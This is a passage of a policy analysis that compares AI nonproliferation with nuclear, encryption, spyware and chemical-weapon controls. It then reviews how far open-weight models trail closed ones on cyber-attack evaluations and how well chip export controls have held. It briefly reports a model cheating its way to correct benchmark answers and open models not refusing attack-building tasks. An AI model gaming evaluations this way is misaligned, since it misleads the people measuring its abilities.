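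Klyman and Piliero also see a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work, whereas Vaynman and Volpe class the two as hard to tell apart. Both are partly right, because the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but a country that buys its fuel abroad needs no such plant. The United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep them from building one. The line is fairly clear where countries have agreed to do without such plants. However, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets members enrich uranium if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so a government can over time get very close to a bomb without breaking the rules.

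Scarce material is only part of the explanation, because about two dozen countries have some ability to make a bomb but have chosen not to. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that started one and 10 that acquired usable weapons. Robichaud attributes the restraint to the superpowers' promises of protection, export rules, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing belief that respectable countries do not build these weapons. He suspects this belief mattered most.

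Controls on nuclear technology were weak at first and became stronger after each shock. Several states with active weapons programmes stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors saw only what members chose to declare. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under inspection. After inspectors found a secret programme in Iraq in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote stricter rules, which 140 states have accepted.

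Sharing civil nuclear technology seems to have done less harm than many people feared. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civil programme makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons effort more likely to attract attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

Control does not deserve credit for the whole gap between Kennedy's 25 nuclear powers and today's nine. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic, those by independent experts more so than those by intelligence agencies. Some of the expected nuclear powers may never have wanted the bomb much. But the forecasts also alarmed governments into acting, which would make a forecast look too pessimistic even if it had been right about what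 would happen without that action.

States have sometimes enforced nuclear nonproliferation by going to war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but it began on the day the IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

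Before the attacks, the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the attacks. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in demanding that Iran let inspectors back in. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about that ability.

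### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law put strong encryption on the same export list as tanks and missiles. Companies could get quick approval to sell software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. That length allows about a trillion different keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found such a key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home were far too long to find this way.

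In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. Somebody put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. US customs officers investigated Zimmermann for about three years over the unlicensed export of a munition, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters also printed the program's code in books, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

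In 1993, the Clinton administration tried another approach, called key escrow, in which people could have strong encryption but the government would hold a spare key. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed a telephone chip called Clipper and gave each chip its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of each key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could combine the halves and listen.

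For this to work, each Clipper phone had to send a block of data identifying the spare key that the police should ask for. The receiving phone refused the call unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed. With only 65,536 possible checksums, this took less than about an hour of computing. The phones would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police could not use the block to find the spare key.

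A bigger problem than this flaw was that Clipper was voluntary, and criminals could use PGP instead. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could listen to. Hardly anyone except the government bought one, and the plan had failed by 1996.

The export limits lasted somewhat longer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. Online shops and banks also needed encryption to protect payments. A federal appeals panel held that the limits on publishing code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relented and let companies export ordinary commercial encryption products with keys of any length to most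 of the world after a single technical review.

Controls on encryption failed because it required no scarce material like enriched uranium. The mathematics was public, programmers in many countries could turn it into software, and the software could be copied for free. Large, law-abiding industries also wanted it to spread. The rules did delay strong encryption, but mostly for ordinary customers outside the United States, whose web browsers used weak keys, while people with secrets to hide could download PGP. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one.

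The US government then put more effort into getting round encryption. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to build networks that the police could tap. The NSA spent about $250 million a year on a programme that included weakening commercial products and standards, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Police forces and spy agencies also learned to break into phones and computers, where they could read messages before encryption or after decryption. Many governments could not build the hacking tools themselves, so they bought them.

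### Intrusion software

By 2012 researchers had found commercial spyware on the devices of activists from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. European companies had made the spyware, and their governments wanted some control over who could buy it. In December 2013 they used the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and then license exports under their own laws. New entries on the lists covered systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a device's protections to take data or run an outsider's commands. They also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such software.

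The negotiators had tried to protect defenders by leaving intrusion software itself off the list. Security researchers objected that this helped them little. To prove a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a working attack and explains it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. That explanation could count as controlled knowledge. When the United States published draft rules in 2015, it received more than 250 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty, although such contests are meant to get flaws fixed.

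The United States withdrew the draft and went back to negotiate. In 2017 the member states exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the part about operating the software. American rules took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Meanwhile the spyware trade grew. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. The trade grew partly because officials approved sales that needed export licences. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists but is not a member, licensed the company NSO to sell its Pegasus spyware to foreign governments, some of which used it against journalists. Italy gave the company Hacking Team a single licence covering many countries and withdrew it only in 2016.

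This failure differed from the one with encryption because the sellers were known companies, and their governments could have blocked more of their sales. Nobody knows how many sales the rules prevented, because companies do not disclose the sales they chose not to pursue. The United States later turned to punishing conduct, putting NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 and restricting its own agencies' use of risky commercial spyware in 2023.

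The drafters' trouble with definitions applies directly to AI. A model like Mythos Preview proves that a flaw is real by writing a working attack, as a security researcher does, so a rule that covers attackers will easily cover defenders too.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons have spread less than one would expect, given how hard they are to control physically. Ordinary factories and laboratories use much of the same equipment, and Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin. Yet few states are known to have kept such weapons in recent decades. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2023 its inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. The convention also lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no member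 has ever used this right. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.

The restraint probably owes a lot to widespread disgust at these weapons, but it may owe as much to their limited military value, since wind can blow gas back and troops can wear protective suits. There have also been serious violations. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty, and Syria's government used sarin on its own people in 2013. A norm of this kind can work on governments that care about their reputation or fear retaliation. It had no effect on Aum Shinrikyo, and most advocates of AI nonproliferation worry mainly about small groups like it.

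### Whether AI is more like uranium or like code

A handful of cases is too few to estimate the odds that control of AI would succeed. There has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it without the treaty to see what would have happened. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that several of them warn about this. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Nuclear technology depended on a scarce material, and both superpowers wanted to control it, while encryption had no such material or superpower agreement, and a powerful industry opposed controls. The cases can still show how a control failed and whether the same thing could happen with AI.

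Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control because outsiders cannot see the code that determines whether a system is military or civilian, and because armies and companies are building AI into almost everything. They conclude that states may do better to agree on behaviour than to limit capabilities. Klyman and Piliero make a similar proposal and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use hacking to steal intellectual property. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking that pledge, so the precedent is not very encouraging. States can also invoke such agreements only after someone has done the damage, and the agreements do not bind criminals.

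Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so limiting it would prevent much more beneficial use. It also has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

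They add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. This describes military logistics and intelligence analysis well, but it is less convincing for terrorism, where a fixed level of ability may be enough and an old model can stay as dangerous as an old bomb. In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn were uncertain whether AI would really help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction.

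The case for treating chips like fissile material is that they are physical objects with few makers and are hard to hide in large numbers. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which concluded that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than nuclear verification if states focused on chips and started developing verification methods early. Robichaud also thinks computing power is the most likely bottleneck. He thinks the nuclear example should reassure people whose first AI rules look weak, because the NPT took decades to become effective.

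A limit on chips might also avoid part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Under a cap on the size of training runs, like the one in Barnett's plan, inspectors would only have to measure a run, not work out whether it was military or civilian. But the cap would also stop useful civilian models, whereas the NPT attracted members partly by promising them help with nuclear power. Inspectors in a data centre might also see the work of many companies, so states would want methods that measure the use of chips and reveal nothing else.

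Some differences between chips and uranium are hard to overcome. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Scher, who wants governments to be able to enforce a halt in AI development, cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to develop about half of the new methods in two leading open-weight models. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Most importantly, a model can be copied without another training run, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

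Chips therefore resemble uranium when the aim is to limit who can train the next frontier model. Once someone has published a model's weights, they are more like PGP. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can still give a country time before its competitors catch up. Like Toner, they ask what it should do with that time.

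## How far openly available models trail the most advanced ones

How long a delay lasts depends on how soon anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one. Several groups have measured this lag since 2025, and their estimates for the leading open-weight models range from three to ten months. They tested different abilities and calculated the lag differently, so some figures that seem to conflict measure different things.

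### Turning a score into months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap in score was about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months, or 8 points, so far that year, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

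The gap in points is the daily difference between the best score overall and the best score by an open-weight model, averaged over the period. To express the gap in months, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

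For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. A month later it would be at least six months behind, even if no closed developer had released anything new.

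Epoch's average is lower than this because it allows for error in the scores. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous threshold. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

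Little can be concluded from the rise from three months to four, because the first figure covers nearly three years and the second only five months. Epoch also recalculates the whole scale as results come in, so the size of a point changes. o3 and GPT-5 were about six points apart in the October data but less than three apart in the May data.

These figures are for the largest open-weight models, which few people could run at home. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, for instance, has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the most advanced models within a year. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject up to late October 2026, has no newer estimate. The one-year figure is more relevant to Toner's warning that governments would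 end up having to watch people's home computers.

### Measuring the lag in hacking

A general index is a poor measure of any one dangerous skill. In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of models' cyber skills alone. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and only eight require an expert with ten or more years in the field.

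GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as two closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models write 20 times as much text, the same closed models were still the closest matches.

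AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

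AISI considers the network test weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It is also hard to know why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep following such a long plan.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A user could therefore make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures are based on advertised prices, and actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. On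 a hard task that needs only one successful attempt, running a cheaper model many times could make up for some of its lag.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. It places GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

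CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from school and psychological testing, where examiners use one set of answers to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and fitted cyber skills separately. On its charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points below it should solve about one in eleven. The formula gives each model only one ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing cyberattacks gets a middling score that describes neither skill well.

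UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in July, just before the planned release of its weights. They could run only a few tests. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

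The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is very uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench. CAISI had earlier measured GPT-5.5, released in April, at 40.7% on the same benchmark, so in July Kimi K3 still trailed a model nearly three months older.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They liken it to Mythos Preview because both models can build a complete attack without human help, though that doesn't mean both do it equally well. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of cyber skills. That is level with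 the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available each day since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
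| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends on the test and can disappear on some. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.AI's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored below both. Outside cyber security, Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind at understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

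Easy tests also hide differences between models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the closed model Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Both got nearly everything right on a set of school mathematics problems. But on PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

CAISI has also never published PortBench, so developers cannot train for it. Z.AI claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on a well-known public software test and by 36 on PortBench. Some of that difference may be due to PortBench being harder, but Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It suspects that their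 developers work harder at raising their scores on public ones.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that Chinese developers of open-weight models focus slightly more on benchmark scores than US companies do, because they need to look close to the frontier to attract money and users. The essay argues that closed models are usually more reliable than open ones with similar scores, especially for a user who keeps bringing new kinds of problems. This suggests that the lag in everyday use is longer than the lag on benchmarks. It may not be much longer for criminals, though. The essay expects open-weight models to do well at repetitive tasks, and trying the same attack on thousands of machines is one.

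A model can also cheat to reach a correct answer, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer would count that as a success. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some of its correct answers this way.

The estimates also differ in how they count the lag. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Epoch's general index also includes the time until the next one. If a new open-weight model arrives every two months and is always four months behind on its first day, the lag grows from four months to six before the next release and averages five. Epoch's general figure is still one of the lowest because its generous rule for catching up reduces the measured lag.

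All of these methods date a closed model from its release or announcement. Leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch warns that its figure may be too low. Open models could trail the best model in existence by months more than they trail the best one on sale. A company that lets defenders use an unreleased model therefore gives them a longer head start than the published figures suggest.

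### Whether a matching score means a matching danger

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of its ten runs. If every run has a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. But the simulated network was designed so that the attack could be completed, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. On a real network, failed attempts might well alert somebody.

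In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.2 did better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

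When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code is public before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would require only one click from the victim. An attacker can therefore use an older model, as long as it produces a working attack before the update reaches users.

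Benchmarks can also understate the danger of open-weight models relative to closed ones. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack. A criminal may therefore get more help from an open-weight model than from a closed one with a higher score.

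In biology, the step from a good answer to a dangerous result is much bigger, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with this step. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training covered safety and the basics of using AI models. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

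The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

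The range is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that AI had not turned most novices into competent virologists in 2025, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

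The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped, participants did not have to buy anything suspicious, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only four hours of training in using AI models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

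The models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in the seventh of eight weeks. These models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology make far fewer such mistakes. They add that better tools could help and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

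By April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. If that index reflects ability in biology, the trial may be a rough guide to how much a free model could help a novice that spring. It is a much weaker guide to the closed models of the time, such as GPT-5.5, which scored 158. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. An open-weight model can catch up with the frontier in about that time, so the models tested in trials like this will usually have been overtaken by the time the results are published.

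### Whether controls cause the lag

Open-weight models would lag even without controls, because followers nearly always have less money and start later. In the earlier illustration, which assumed no restrictions and costs falling by a factor of 3 a year, a developer with half the leader's budget was 7.6 months behind. That is longer than most of the lags in the table.

Interconnects finds it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead from mid-2025 to mid-2026, given how much more computing power their developers have. The essay attributes the gap mainly to economics. It expects Chinese developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to fall behind three to nine months after that. If this happens, the lag will grow without any new restriction, and officials might be tempted to credit export controls. The essay also doubts that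 new rules on distillation would be the deciding factor.

AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities grew slightly. Many of the same Chinese developers, working under the same US chip controls, made the models behind both estimates. The trends therefore don't settle whether the controls are working, since critics could cite AISI's estimate and supporters could cite Epoch's.

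Working out how much a control contributes to the lag requires knowing how quickly the same developers would have caught up without it. Governments need this information when they decide whether to tighten or drop a control. Defenders can plan without it, because a hospital has the same few months to patch its systems whatever causes the lag.

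## How well controls on chips, model copies and released weights have held

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American AI companies have tried to stop rivals from copying their models, and some researchers have tried to make published models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. All three have had some effect, though often on something other than the spread of any given capability.

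### Chip controls since 2022

The first rules covered chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the United States restricted these versions too, but Chinese companies had already bought many. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

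In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries could have bought a limited number, and China would have remained shut out. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. It therefore did not restrict open release, which spreads a capability most completely. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

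The policy loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump said that the United States would allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The H200 computes about as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

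The rules tightened again on 19 November 2026. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Most sales to US-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt, but exporters must report them. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

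### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

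These estimates are uncertain because successful smuggling leaves few records. The firmest part of Epoch's estimate is the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that it traced through indictments and investigative reporting. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but those reasons can't easily explain a gap this large.

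Enforcement has been slow, given that the leading AI companies release several generations of models in two years. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations. They also described an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, over possible export violations. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the inquiry was still open in November 2026.

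Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. The rules restricted where chips went, so a customer in Beijing could legally use chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of more than fifty tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. (They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section with this figure.) *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much computing power Chinese customers rent or, as far as its author knows, tell the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot tell how buyers are getting round its rules unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

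The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said in its announcement that remote access should not be a way around restrictions on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s of computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

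The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that work together as one, so a company could stay under it by renting fewer chips at each of many unconnected sites. This is currently a poor way to train a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data. But Barnett warns that better distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, could make small clusters much more useful. The rule is also too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

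### How much computing power the controls have denied China

Despite the smuggling, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years. That figure excludes smuggled chips, and if they made up a third of China's total, as in Epoch's median estimate, the share was closer to 8%.

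*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that inferred how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to judge which chips were there.

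The gap may already be wider. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a data page updated in late November, puts the American site at nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger to between 5% and 6% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will have 141,000 in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, though Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it.

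Without the controls, China would probably still have less computing power than the United States, since American companies spend more. But Chinese companies would not have to rely so heavily on Huawei, whose chips are slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They think export controls, which cover chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips, explain much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up.

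High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy, is Huawei's tightest constraint. In its full report on Huawei, Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times the total computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

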